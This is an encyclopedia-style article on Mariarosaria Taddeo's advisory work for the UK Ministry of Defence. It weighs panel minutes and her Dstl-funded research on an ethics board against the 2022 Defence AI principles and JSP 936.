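# Mariarosaria Taddeo and the UK Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel

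## The panel, the fellowship and Taddeo's place in them

Mariarosaria Taddeo is a philosopher at the University of Oxford who works on digital ethics, especially the ethics of using artificial intelligence (AI) in war and national security. She has advised the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) on the subject since 2021. According to her Oxford Internet Institute staff profile, *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*, she wrote her doctorate at Padua on trust in distributed artificial systems, then worked on information warfare and cybersecurity at two British universities. In January 2016 she joined the institute, an Oxford department that studies the internet and society. She became an associate professor there in January 2020 and has held the title Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies since September 2023. Oxford University Press published her book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence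 in Defence* in 2024.

Taddeo sits on the MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of officials and outside experts who comment on the ministry's AI policy. She also spent several years as Dstl Ethics Fellow, a research post funded by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research arm. It is hard to judge how much either role mattered, partly because the panel's rules restrict what members may reveal and partly because the records of her posts contradict one another.

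The Ministry of Defence (MOD) published the policy she advised on as two documents on 15 June 2022. The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), or Defence AI Strategy, is a plan for adopting AI across the armed forces and the ministry. Its companion, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), is a policy statement on how to do so safely, legally and ethically, and contains the MOD's five ethical principles for AI. In Hansard's *Written Statements* (2022), a defence minister told Parliament that the MOD was issuing the policy statement because getting the ethics right was "a particularly important requirement".

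### What the panel is

The MOD set up the panel with help from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that worked on the responsible use of data and AI, according to the CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). Under the MOD's terms of reference, the panel offers advice, scrutiny and challenge on the MOD's AI principles and on the policies and processes that follow from them. It has no decision-making power and no formal place in the MOD's governance structure. Members join by invitation only.

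The panel's terms name the permanent secretary, the MOD's most senior civil servant, as chair and as the person responsible for advice to ministers on AI ethics. By this route, a point Taddeo makes in a meeting reaches a minister only if an official passes it on. The second permanent secretary, one rank down, took over as chair in October 2021, and the MOD's website still describes the panel as chaired by the holder of that post.

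Four seats go to senior officials and officers because of the posts they hold. The other members come from universities, industry and civil society. The Ministry of Defence (2024) listed fifteen members for January 2024, six of them from the ministry or the armed forces. The other nine included four university academics (Taddeo among them), an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a civil-society group that campaigns on the harm caused by weapons.

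The Ministry of Defence expects panel members to spend about two hours a quarter in meetings and to comment on drafts in between. It promises to send papers at least 48 hours ahead. In an annex to *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry credited the panel with a "key role" in scrutinising the principles, but said it had not been involved in policy on lethal autonomous weapon systems or on AI safety. An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action, though states disagree on the exact definition. Up to June 2022, Taddeo's seat on the panel therefore gave her no formal say in policy on these weapons, one of the most contested parts of military AI.

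### Eleven meetings

Published minutes cover eleven meetings, from 1 March 2021 to 3 December 2025. The first set is titled *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (Ministry of Defence, 2021), and the later sets have the same title or nearly the same. Officials brought a draft of the principles to the first meeting. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the MOD policy team that serves as the panel's secretariat, had written it after more than a year of consultation with over 120 people. Members went through the draft principle by principle and, according to the second set of minutes, discussed a revised version on 26 March. At the third meeting, on 7 October 2021, they discussed how to put the principles into practice. According to the minutes of that meeting, officials hoped to publish within about a fortnight, but they took another eight months. Any influence Taddeo had through the panel on the wording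 of the 2022 policy was therefore limited to these three meetings and whatever members sent in writing.

The other eight meetings came after publication. On 5 July 2022, three weeks after the launch, members discussed what the panel should become. They broadly preferred to remain a "community of expertise", which they thought would protect their independence. According to the July minutes, they also recognised that formal policy-making powers would oblige them to declare interests in companies. Taddeo presented research commissioned by Dstl at the fifth meeting, on 19 April 2023, according to its minutes. On 15 September 2023, members heard how three project teams were applying the principles. The January 2024 minutes cover a House of Lords committee's report on AI in weapon systems and a drone project to help battlefield medics.

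The panel spent most of 2024 on practical matters. The minutes of 24 May are largely about JSP 936, the "Dependable AI" rulebook that turns the principles into instructions for defence teams, which had then been released only within the ministry. The minutes of 26 September cover tools for training developers and assessing ethical risk. The meeting of 19 February 2025 was about agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some independence towards a goal. At the eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, officials asked for ideas on updating the 2022 policy.

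| Date | In the chair | Post given for Taddeo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | Sir Stephen Lovegrove, permanent secretary | Deputy Director, Oxford Digital Ethics Lab |
| 26 March 2021 | Dominic Wilson, director general for security policy (acting) | Deputy Director, Oxford Digital Ethics Lab |
| 7 October 2021 | Laurence Lee, second permanent secretary | Deputy Director, Oxford Digital Ethics Lab |
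| 5 July 2022 | Laurence Lee | Deputy Director, Oxford Digital Ethics Lab |
| 19 April 2023 | Damian Parmenter, director general for delivery and strategy | Associate Professor; Dstl Ethics Fellow |
| 15 September 2023 | Paul Lincoln, second permanent secretary | Professor; Dstl Ethics Fellow |
| 25 January 2024 | Paul Lincoln | Associate Professor; Dstl Ethics Fellow |
| 24 May 2024 | Second permanent secretary (no name given) | Professor |
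| 26 September 2024 | Paul Lincoln | Associate Professor; Dstl Ethics Fellow |
| 19 February 2025 | Paul Lincoln | Associate Professor; Dstl Ethics Fellow |
| 3 December 2025 | Tim Dafforn, chief scientific adviser | Associate Professor; Dstl Ethics Fellow |

Taddeo's name is on all eleven attendance lists. The only other outside member on every list is Peter Lee, professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth. The lists have faults (the one for 24 May 2024 omits the second permanent secretary, who opened the meeting), but they do leave out members who stayed away, so they are decent evidence that she attended. A speaker biography in the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (2024) dates her service from 2022. That must be a mistake, since the minutes of 1 March 2021 record several comments under her initials.

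The MOD originally intended the panel to settle into quarterly meetings. It met eleven times in four years and nine months, a little over half that rate, with three gaps of about nine months. At two hours each, the meetings gave about fifteen people roughly 22 hours of discussion in total. In December 2025, members said the MOD could do more to make time for the panel by convening it more often. The secretariat promised a schedule. Defence had just been reorganised, and officials had yet to confirm who would chair the panel in future. No minutes of a 2026 meeting have come to light, but the panel may still have met, since the MOD took about three years to publish the minutes of its first sessions.

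### What members may disclose

Under the terms of reference, outside members are "welcome to talk publicly about AI in Defence in general terms", but they "must not disclose details of Panel discussions", except for "what the MOD puts into the public domain". They also may not share the papers that the MOD gives them for panel business without its formal authorisation.

Taddeo can therefore publish her views on military AI, and has done so at book length. But she cannot say that she gave the panel the same views, or that officials rejected them, unless the MOD has already made the exchange public. Her public silence on a point doesn't show that she failed to object to it on the panel. Where her published views agree with the policy, the agreement alone doesn't show who persuaded whom, and she is obliged not to explain it.

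The MOD decides how much the rule covers, and has relaxed it over time. Under the original terms it kept minutes but did not publish them. As late as August 2023 outsiders could read them only through a freedom of information request, which is how Drone Wars UK, the campaign group that published *Military AI* (2023), obtained its copies. In September 2023 the MOD agreed to publish the minutes of future meetings, and by May 2024 it had also released the earlier ones. Taddeo is now free to discuss whatever is in the published minutes, but the MOD redacted a good deal, including nearly all of her own presentation of April 2023, along with her contribution to the discussion that followed.

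### The Dstl fellowship

Taddeo's link with Dstl predates the panel. On 13 May 2020 the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Turing appoints Dstl Ethics Fellow Mariarosaria Taddeo* (2020) announced that she would lead a two-year research project at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the national institute for data science and AI. A joint Dstl-Turing fellowship scheme and the Turing's own defence and security programme funded the project. She was to study when defence can justifiably use AI, how far people can trust it, and who bears moral responsibility for what an autonomous system does. She was also to draw up ethical guidelines for moving the technology from research into use, and to produce guidance that would feed into policy.

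An advertisement from the previous year suggests that policy work was part of the job from the start. In Queen Mary University of London's *Job Opportunity*, which had a closing date of 25 September 2019, the Turing sought a visiting fellow in digital ethics who would split the week between the Turing and Dstl and, among other duties, help develop MOD policy on the ethical use of AI. The advertisement does not name Taddeo, and the job title differs from hers, but it was probably for the same post, because its sentence about ethical guidelines for responsible innovation appears almost unchanged in the notice of her appointment.

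The fellowship's start and end dates are less clear. Her Oxford profile dates it between 2021 and 2025, although the announcement came in May 2020. The work may have started some months after the appointment, or the profile's dates may be imprecise. The fellowship ran well past the two years first planned, since the institute's lecture biography still listed her as Dstl Ethics Fellow in March 2024, with a current Dstl project on ethical principles for AI in defence. The profile describes the fellowship in the past tense, which is the best evidence that it has ended.

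The panel's minutes are unreliable on this point. In December 2025 the MOD still listed her as Dstl Ethics Fellow, but the same entry called her an associate professor, although she had become a professor in September 2023. The entry matches the one in the June 2022 membership list word for word, so the secretariat had most likely been copying it forward. Her entries for September 2023 and May 2024 gave the new title correctly, but the May 2024 entry omitted the fellowship, which reappeared four months later.

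After the fellowship, Dstl paid for a further project at Oxford, from June 2025 to February 2026, in which Taddeo and three colleagues studied how to govern defence AI ethically. The project has its own page in the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Ethics of AI in Defence*. For most of the panel's life, and perhaps all of it, she was therefore advising a ministry that also funded her research. The MOD disclosed this connection in its 2022 policy, which lists both her Oxford post and her Dstl post. The panel's terms of reference also require members to declare conflicts of interest and the MOD to publish them, but as of May 2024 the secretariat had not yet collected the declarations. Dstl also funded work by another panel member, David Whetham, a professor of military ethics at King's College London. According to the September 2024 minutes, a team he led had won a competitive Dstl contract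 to build the ministry's AI ethics training tool.

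## What the minutes and the 2022 policy text show

Anything Taddeo contributed through the panel went into a framework that other people had already designed. When the panel first met, on 1 March 2021, officials had finished a long consultation with over 80 organisations and drafted five principles. Judging from the Ministry of Defence's minutes, the drafts were titled Humanity, Accountability, Explainability and Understanding, Bias and Harm Mitigation, and Reliability. The June 2022 policy also has five principles, on the same subjects and in the same order, and the last two kept their titles.

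She may have influenced the principles before that. The Ministry of Defence wrote in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* that it had developed them through interviews, roundtables and workshops, and had tested them against hypothetical uses of AI, but it did not name the people it consulted. The Oxford Internet Institute had announced Taddeo's Dstl fellowship almost ten months before the panel met, so officials could well have approached her during the consultation, though there is no published evidence that they did.

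### The three meetings of 2021

At the first meeting, officials asked members about each principle. They asked whether the wording of Humanity differed enough from the principles of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, whether references to "context-specific levels of human control" weakened Accountability, and whether Explainability or Understanding would set the higher standard. They also asked whether Bias and Harm Mitigation was too narrow, and whether to include safety or trust in Reliability. Officials therefore had their own doubts before any member commented on the draft, and some of the members' comments that day were answers to these questions.

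On 26 March officials presented a revised draft, which the Ministry of Defence's minutes say was based on the panel's earlier feedback. It still had a Humanity principle. Members discussed whether that principle should include wider concerns such as environmental damage, whether the draft should explain the benefits of human control, and whether there might be an ethical obligation to develop some kinds of AI. They also discussed how ethics relates to regulation, and distinguished the "hard" ethics on which law rests from the "soft" ethics that guides norms and decisions. The minutes do not record who made these points, so it is unclear which, if any, were Taddeo's. The chair promised another draft, and the secretariat set the next meeting for 5 July.

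The panel did not meet again until 7 October. According to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, officials then reported "minor wording changes" in response to members' written comments. That phrase covers only the changes that officials attributed to those comments. Officials may have made larger changes in the 25 days between the two March meetings, and they had another eight months before publication. The written comments and the successive drafts remain unpublished.

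### Taddeo's four comments

The minutes of 1 March are more useful, because officials put speakers' initials beside many of the points. Taddeo's initials, MRT, appear beside four comments. Merel Ekelhof, an exchange officer at the US Joint AI Center, has six, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 has five. Nick Colosimo of BAE Systems, Darrell Jaya-Ratnam of the firm DIEM Analytics and Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton also have four each. The comments are officials' summaries, and several have no initials.

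The table shows Taddeo's four comments beside the published text. The draft column contains little for the two principles because only their draft titles and a few phrases are known.

| Subject | Starting point, 1 March 2021 | Taddeo's comment | What others said | Published text, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | NATO's definition: a system that carries out a task normally requiring human intelligence | Build on NATO's definition, but concentrate on ethical questions and practical problems; avoid science-fiction worries and oversimplification | Ramchurn wanted a clear definition; Lovegrove, in the chair, agreed with Taddeo | A family of general-purpose technologies that may enable machines to do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do them |
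| First principle | Humanity | Risky wording, because nobody disputes that AI must be humane; could distract from the wide range of uses | Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam: problematic, unclear, overlaps with IHL. Ekelhof: add military necessity, avoid IHL language. Dapo Akande, an Oxford professor: overlap is acceptable if standards don't fall below IHL | Human-centricity: assess and consider effects on humans, good and bad, across the system's life |
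| Second principle | Accountability, with references to levels of human control | Responsibility and accountability are different; moral responsibility should underpin accountability | Jaya-Ratnam: defence tradition already separates the two. Moyes and Ekelhof: separate accountability from control | Responsibility: establish human responsibility clearly, "ensuring accountability", and define how humans exercise control |
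| Britain's international role | Lovegrove: promote ethical AI use on the international stage | The UK can show real leadership (the rest is redacted) | Lovegrove, closing the meeting: the UK should take a leadership role | The principles will form the core of the UK's approach to international norms |

The MOD's published definition of AI keeps NATO's core and adds a clause about learning from data. Officials most likely copied that clause from the UK's National AI Strategy of 2021, which contains the same wording and which the MOD quotes near the front of the Defence AI Strategy. The clause resembles a point Taddeo had made, that the ethical challenges arise when AI "develops and learns" beyond the direction its developers gave it. The MOD's own additions were "family of general-purpose technologies" and "or biological", and neither appears in the summary of what she said.

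Her underlying concern with systems that learn matches the policy more closely. Three of the five principles (responsibility, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) refer to systems that learn or evolve over time, but the March draft may already have contained these passages. As for science fiction, the challenges listed in the policy are practical: biased data, unpredictable behaviour and effects on staff. The Defence AI Strategy, however, commits the MOD to considering "extreme and even existential risks". It is not clear from a one-line summary whether Taddeo would have considered those science fiction.

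Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam worried that the Humanity principle overlapped with IHL, in which humanity is one of four core principles. Taddeo was concerned instead that a principle nobody could oppose might do little to guide anyone. The published version partly addresses her concern. It requires the MOD to assess a system's effects on people, which a project team can fail to do, and it expressly applies to everything "from the back office to the battlefield". But the explanatory text still includes the aims that people be "treated with respect" and that effects be "as positive as possible", and it is hard to imagine anyone objecting to either.

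The minutes also give no sign that she proposed the replacement. The title changed after 26 March, and officials' own question about IHL would have been reason enough to change it. Some of the new content probably had other sources. Ekelhof had asked for a reference to military necessity, and the published principle includes one. The references to environmental impacts, and to a "strong ethical case" for using AI where it leads to better outcomes, correspond to the anonymous discussion at the second meeting.

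The change from Accountability to Responsibility is the closest match of the four. Roughly, people are accountable when they have to answer to someone for an outcome, and morally responsible when they deserve praise or blame for it. An organisation can make an officer accountable for a system the officer could neither understand nor control, which leaves open whether the officer deserves blame. Taddeo wanted the moral question to come first. The published principle is titled "Responsibility" and treats accountability as following from it. Its explanation adds that humans, "as unique moral agents", must always be responsible for the ethical use of AI in defence.

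The MOD adopted the order Taddeo wanted, but the text below the title leaves out most of the philosophical distinction between responsibility and accountability. The policy defines neither term. Apart from the phrase about moral agents, most of the explanation covers who owns the risk, which supplier answers for which component, and whether the "designated duty holder" is satisfied. These are organisational responsibilities, which are closer to accountability than to moral responsibility. The MOD also kept "Responsibility & Accountability" together under one heading in its list of challenges.

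It is unclear from the minutes whether Taddeo wanted human control to have its own principle. Directly below her comment on accountability is a point with no initials, which states that appropriate human control leads to suitable levels of responsibility and that meaningful control is complex enough to deserve its own principle. The note-taker may have been continuing her remarks or summarising someone else's, so the point shouldn't be credited to her. Moyes and Ekelhof, whose initials do appear, both wanted accountability separated from control. The MOD refused and kept control inside the second principle, under which the means of control are supposed to underpin responsibility. Ekelhof had herself given a possible reason for this when she observed that control might not be a relevant concept beyond weapons, since other tools already involve a great deal of automation. If the point without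 initials was Taddeo's, the MOD rejected the largest change she is known to have suggested.

Her comment on leadership is the weakest evidence of her influence, because the unredacted part expresses a view that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) held before she joined. In the panel's terms of reference, dated April 2020, the MOD had already written of showing British values "on the international stage", and Lovegrove had made the same point when he opened the meeting. The redacted part may be more specific.

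### From a match to influence

Comparing other members' comments with the policy in the same way helps test these matches. Ekelhof's comments match it better than Taddeo's. She asked for references to the system lifecycle, and four of the five published principles contain one. She wanted the principles to sound less like burdens on defence, and the policy promises to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. But the lifecycle references may not have come from her, because the CDEI reported that its initial research had already pointed to a framework covering the whole life of a system. A change of title is a less specific match, so it could also have come from another source.

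David Whetham attended on 1 March but has no comments marked with his initials, and he missed the second meeting. Yet King's College London's *King's academic advises government on the ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) credited him with "vital insight which helped shape the ethical guidelines". That may be accurate, since he could have commented in writing or made one of the anonymous points. If so, the minutes miss a good deal of what members contributed, Taddeo included. The university press office may also have overstated his role. Either way, at least two panel members have some claim to the same short text, and counting initials can't show how much of it is due to each.

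Officials had their own reasons to keep editing the principles. In October 2021 they told the panel that the second permanent secretary had shared the principles with defence chiefs. The CDEI wanted the framework to harmonise with those of Britain's allies. The CDEI's summary on publication day also contains wording that the panel's minutes do not explain. It gives four of the principles exactly as the MOD published them, but its version of reliability requires systems to be "demonstrably safe" as well as reliable, robust and secure, and calls for regular monitoring and audit. The MOD's one-sentence statement of the principle includes neither the word "safe" nor the audit, though the explanation below it does require regular review and testing. The most likely explanation is that the CDEI was working from another draft. If so, officials were still changing the principle's headline wording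 at a stage the public record doesn't cover.

Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023) reported that Taddeo told the Lords committee the panel had so far received drafts and given feedback. That is consistent with the minutes and with limited influence. She probably helped to move the second principle from accountability towards responsibility. On Humanity, she was one of at least four members who criticised the draft wording, and the others' legal objection was closer to what already worried officials. Other factors better explain the definition and the text on international leadership.

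### Autonomous weapons and safety

The annex on the panel in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* excludes policy on autonomous weapons and AI safety from the panel's role, which limits any claim about its influence. Some of the document's most consequential passages concern those policies. The Ministry of Defence declared that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, and that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". It explained that people could exercise control by setting a system's operating limits in advance instead of supervising it in real time, for example when a ship has to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a human can react.

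The panel was less separate from the weapons policy in practice than the annex suggests. At the October 2021 meeting, officials agreed to review the material on autonomous weapons in the forthcoming document. A redacted point appears shortly before that action in the minutes, so members had probably raised the subject. Members also stressed transparency about their role and asked the MOD to publish their names. That request may have contributed to the disclaimer, since members who were about to be publicly associated with a weapons policy had good reason to want the limits of their involvement on record. The ethical principles also bear on the weapons policy indirectly, because the MOD described them as driving its approach to autonomous weapons.

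Still, there is little reason to doubt the disclaimer. When the panel met on 5 July 2022, members were responding to an already published policy when they remarked on a "subtle change of focus" towards context-appropriate human involvement, according to the Ministry of Defence's minutes. Nothing in the 2021 minutes links Taddeo to that phrase. On safety, the MOD relied mainly on its existing regulations and on the Defence Safety Authority, its internal regulator, and no comment on that subject is marked as hers either.

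### What the MOD has claimed for the panel

The MOD has described the panel's contribution in increasingly generous terms. In the 2022 annex it credited the panel with scrutiny and advice on the "crafting" of the principles, and in the main text of the same document it credited the panel with a "crucial role supporting the development of the Principles". On its web page about the panel, the MOD claims that the panel's expertise "underpinned the development" of the principles and is central to efforts to apply them. That page may now be out of date, since the MOD has replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026).

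"Underpinned" is too strong, because it suggests that the principles rest on the panel's expertise. Officials had drafted all five before the panel met, and they reported that its written comments led only to minor changes of wording. "Scrutiny and advice" is a fair description. The MOD also had an interest in using the stronger word, because a list of independent experts lends credibility to a policy whose stated aims include retaining public trust. The advice may still have been useful, since small changes of wording can matter in a text that teams across defence are expected to follow. Lovegrove told members that outsiders would scrutinise the exact language.

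The Defence AI Strategy gives the panel less prominence. It credits the principles to the Ministry of Defence's collaboration with the CDEI and does not mention the panel at that point. The panel appears once in the main text, in a chapter on partnership with industry and universities, as one of the forums through which the ministry will invite scrutiny and challenge. Taddeo is not named there. The Alan Turing Institute, where she held her fellowship, appears several times as a research partner, but it is a large organisation and those references are not evidence of her influence.

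Nothing in the strategy beyond the principles can be confidently traced to her. Most of it deals with skills, data, computing power, procurement and industrial policy, and none of her four comments touches on these. The closest candidates for her influence are the definition of AI, which probably came from the National AI Strategy, and the chapter on shaping AI worldwide, which develops an aim the MOD already had. The strategy's warning against a "race to the bottom" in military AI is closer to a remark by Moyes, who had told the panel not to assume that lower ethical standards bring military advantage.

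Taddeo's next comment in the minutes came on 5 July 2022, too late to affect either document. The panel was discussing how to put the principles into practice, and Colosimo suggested a matrix showing how far a project complied at each stage. Taddeo replied that the MOD should avoid being too prescriptive. She thought it should give teams a methodology, with guidance on trade-offs and options.

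## The research Dstl commissioned from her

Dstl was already funding Taddeo's research on the ethics of military AI when she told the panel in July 2022 that the MOD should give project teams a methodology with guidance on trade-offs. The research gave her a second way to advise the MOD, and it is better documented than her work on the panel. The panel's rules restrict what she can reveal about its meetings, but she and her co-authors published their main results in journals, where anyone can compare them with the MOD's later rules.

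### An alternative set of principles

Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues published five principles of their own in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* on 13 October 2021, six days after the panel's third meeting. Two of the four authors, David McNeish and Elizabeth Edgar, worked at Dstl, and Dstl almost certainly paid for the paper too. Taddeo and her colleagues reprinted it in 2022 as a book chapter under the same title, with a disclaimer whose last sentence is almost identical to one in two 2024 papers that name Dstl as a funder.

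Taddeo and her co-authors sorted military AI by purpose, because people can easily put the same software to a new use. "Sustainment and support" covers back-office work, logistics and the protection of a force's own networks. "Adversarial and non-kinetic" uses are mainly cyber operations, defensive or offensive. "Adversarial and kinetic" uses are combat uses, from software that helps identify targets to lethal autonomous weapons. Ethical requirements accumulate from one class to the next, so an offensive cyber operation needs safeguards against escalation as well as the transparency expected of a logistics system.

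| Principle in the 2021 paper | Main demand | Nearest MOD principle |
|---|---|---|
| Justified and overridable uses | Weigh ethical risks against benefits before adopting or rejecting AI; keep the ability to reverse the decision | Human-centricity, in part |
| Just and transparent systems and processes | Avoid undue discrimination; respect just war theory; make systems explainable, traceable and open to ethical audit | Understanding; bias and harm mitigation |
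| Human moral responsibility | Hold only humans morally responsible for what AI systems do | Responsibility |
| Meaningful human control | Treat control as a principle in its own right | Responsibility, in part |
| Reliable AI systems | Test and monitor systems | Reliability |

The two sets of principles differ most in scope. Taddeo and colleagues wrote theirs only for support and non-kinetic uses and left combat to a later stage of the project, whereas the MOD applies its five to all uses of AI, including weapons. Her team's principles also refer directly to just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how it is right to fight.

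In March 2021, a speaker whom the panel's minutes do not identify said that human control deserved its own principle. Three months later, Taddeo and her co-authors submitted a paper that gave it one, which makes it more likely that she was the speaker. The policy comes nearest to her distinction between moral responsibility and accountability when it describes humans as "unique moral agents". But Taddeo and her colleagues held that AI systems can count as moral agents, because their actions have moral value, although they cannot bear moral responsibility. The MOD's phrase contradicts that view, so it probably came from someone else.

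Before setting out their own principles, the authors criticised those of the US Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon. They objected that the board did not define "appropriate" human judgement, and that its traceability principle addressed how well staff understand AI when it should have addressed the transparency of the technology itself. The first objection also applies to the MOD's principle of understanding, because it requires relevant people to understand systems "appropriately". The MOD's principle partly meets the second objection by requiring designers to build in ways of understanding a system.

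None of this shows that the paper shaped the 2022 policy. Officials had drafted all five MOD principles before Taddeo and her co-authors submitted it, and she had seen the drafts, so where the paper's principles agree with the MOD's, either set could have influenced the other.

### From a principle to a requirement

By 2023 the MOD had its principles, but its project teams needed to know how to apply them. In *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) noted that general principles may change very little on their own. They cited an experiment in which software developers and students who had seen a code of ethics answered test cases no differently from those who had not. They argued that checklists and audits do not solve this, because somebody must first decide what a principle means in a given case. They proposed that an independent ethics board do this,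 working in three steps.

The board first divides an AI system's life into stages. The authors suggested six: procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. For each stage, the board lists what happens, who is accountable and which ethical risks can arise. It would miss risks if it used too few stages, but too many would make the guidance unmanageable. The authors did not want to borrow a ready-made engineering model, because whoever defines the stages also decides where the principles apply.

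Next, the board interprets each principle and turns it into requirements. The authors borrowed from constitutional courts, which also have to apply short, general texts to particular disputes, and chose "teleological" interpretation, meaning interpretation by purpose. The board asks which values and rights a principle protects, considers the wider commitments around it, such as democratic values and military ethics, and writes requirements that would protect those values in practice. The authors rejected a literal reading because it can defeat a principle's purpose. They also rejected relying on the drafters' intentions, since no legislature had passed the principles, but let the board consult preparatory documents. For the MOD's principles, those documents include unpublished drafts, so an outside board would need the ministry's cooperation.

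In the last step, the board states the conditions under which one principle takes precedence over another when they conflict. For example, one system may be more robust than another but less transparent, and the principles alone aren't enough to choose between them. The board can express these conditions as a tolerance threshold, meaning how strictly a project has to meet a requirement, given the likelihood and impact of the risk in that use.

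The authors' own example applies the MOD's human-centricity principle to a project that wants to buy an AI system. At this stage the buyer is accountable, and the risks include a disproportionate solution, an opaque model and a secretive supplier. The authors took the principle's purpose to be respect for the people a system affects and for the environment, balanced against military necessity. They derived four sample requirements from it:

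- an analysis of the ethical risks, with an effective plan to mitigate them
- a cost-benefit analysis showing military or organisational value, and that any breach of rights is proportionate
- evidence that the system is more sustainable than the alternatives
- evidence that the supplier has sound policies on transparency and traceability.

The project could not move on to design until it had met all four. Suppose, though, that the supplier can trace only part of its development process. There is then a risk that nobody can establish who was responsible for an error. The risk is the same in a logistics system and a targeting system, but the impact is far greater in targeting. A board might therefore accept the gap in the logistics system but hold back the targeting system until the supplier had closed it.

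Taddeo and colleagues called their requirements purely hypothetical, because no such board had produced them. They also left it to later research to work out how to apply the method in practice. They gave no scale for the thresholds and no test of how much evidence is enough, so a project team could not have used the paper as a manual. The paper explains how a board should reason, and the answers would depend heavily on the board's members.

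In a companion paper, *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) reviewed the literature on AI governance and found five areas where writers of guidance have to make trade-offs: how to model a system's life cycle, whom to involve, what accountability is meant to achieve, how to audit, and how to make systems transparent and traceable. For example, internal auditors can see more of a system, but people have little reason to trust an organisation that is checked only by itself. Numerical measures help to predict a system's performance, but they can't capture how the meaning of fairness changes from one setting to another.

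Blanchard and colleagues also examined guidance from the US and Australian defence establishments. They criticised the American documents mainly for leaving hard ethical judgements to developers and operators who may lack the expertise. The 2024 method paper calls this "ethics devolution", and preventing it is one of the board's main purposes.

### The ethics board

The proposed board would need expertise in AI and its ethics, military ethics, just war theory, national security, civil rights, international law and the ministry's own procedures. Taddeo and colleagues also wanted it to represent those affected by military AI, including at least the defence institution, technology suppliers, civil society and non-governmental organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. Civil society and the non-governmental organisations would speak for non-combatants. Members would reason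 together until they reached conclusions that all sides could accept as fair, a procedure taken from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

The paper defines the board's powers less clearly than its membership. Under the proposal, the ministry should treat the board's requirements as conditions a project must meet to proceed. "Where necessary", the board might rule on whether a project had met them, which would make it a gatekeeper for at least some projects. The paper does not explicitly give the board a veto, though the companion paper lists advisory panels with a veto among other researchers' proposals. To limit the workload, the board could set default requirements for low-risk systems and examine only the riskier ones individually.

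Independence from the ministry was essential to the design. Taddeo and her co-authors feared that an organisation interpreting its own principles would choose the most convenient reading. They also thought that staff would take ethics more seriously if they could rely on outside expertise. But they did not explain who would appoint and pay the members, or what would happen if the members could not agree.

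In the research, independence means that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) cannot control how its principles are interpreted, whereas to the panel it meant freedom from responsibility for the MOD's decisions. In July 2022, according to the MOD's minutes, panel members broadly preferred to remain an informal "community of expertise" and valued flexible, open discussion. The minutes do not record whether Taddeo agreed. In April 2023, Peter Lee said that members should not be held accountable for the department's actions.

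Both concerns are reasonable, but a single body would struggle to satisfy both. A board that decides whether a weapon project may proceed shares some responsibility for the result. An informal panel avoids that responsibility, but officials set its agenda and can disregard its advice. The members' point about declaring company interests is weaker, since the panel's terms of reference already include a request for declarations.

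Secrecy is a more serious problem for the board. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of dialogue requires members to know a good deal about the case, which is hard to arrange in defence. They also left open how far outside participants should be held responsible for mistakes made under guidance they helped write, which is close to the worry Lee raised.

### How the MOD received the proposal

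At the July 2022 meeting, officials promised to bring options for the panel's future role to the next one, on 19 April 2023. Taddeo presented her method at that April meeting. According to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, Dstl had commissioned the research to provide the "conceptual approach and evidence needed to underpin the MOD's policy making". Because the minutes are redacted, the published paper is only a rough guide to the rest of her presentation, especially since the authors held an expert workshop in May and submitted the paper in July.

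The reaction was favourable but cautious. Darrell Jaya-Ratnam endorsed her approach. Richard Moyes thought there was not yet a clear direction and that concrete case studies could help refine the method. Another participant, whose name is redacted, referred to a "discursive ethics board".

Earlier in the same meeting, Chris Moore-Bick, a senior MOD policy official, had presented a draft on putting the principles into practice. He described it as an "idealised end state". The MOD later described JSP 936 in nearly the same terms, so the draft was probably an early version of that rulebook or a paper leading to it. If so, officials had already begun designing their own system when Taddeo presented hers.

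In January 2024, Moore-Bick told the panel that her paper "set out a useful vision" for a board with greater decision-making powers than the panel had. He singled out the idea of tolerance thresholds and said that the MOD was "considering the learnings". According to the Ministry of Defence's minutes, he then listed as options a transparency report, more case studies for the panel and opportunities to advise on the work of the Defence AI Centre, the MOD's technical hub for AI. None would have given the panel power over a project. Members agreed that the options were a useful way forward.

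### JSP 936 beside her method

The public version of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, followed in November 2024. It turned the principles into compulsory and recommended actions, as Taddeo had wanted, but the MOD kept the decisions within its own hierarchy.

| Question | Taddeo and colleagues' method | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the principles? | An independent board | MOD policy staff in general; project teams in each case |
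| How are a system's stages defined? | The board defines them around ethical risks | Each project chooses a suitable model |
| What changes with the level of risk? | How strictly a project must meet a requirement | How senior the approver must be |
| Who settles conflicts between principles? | The board, by setting rules of precedence | Project teams |
| Who checks the result? | The board may rule; audits are recommended | Senior officers and executive boards, with independent assurance advised for larger or riskier projects |

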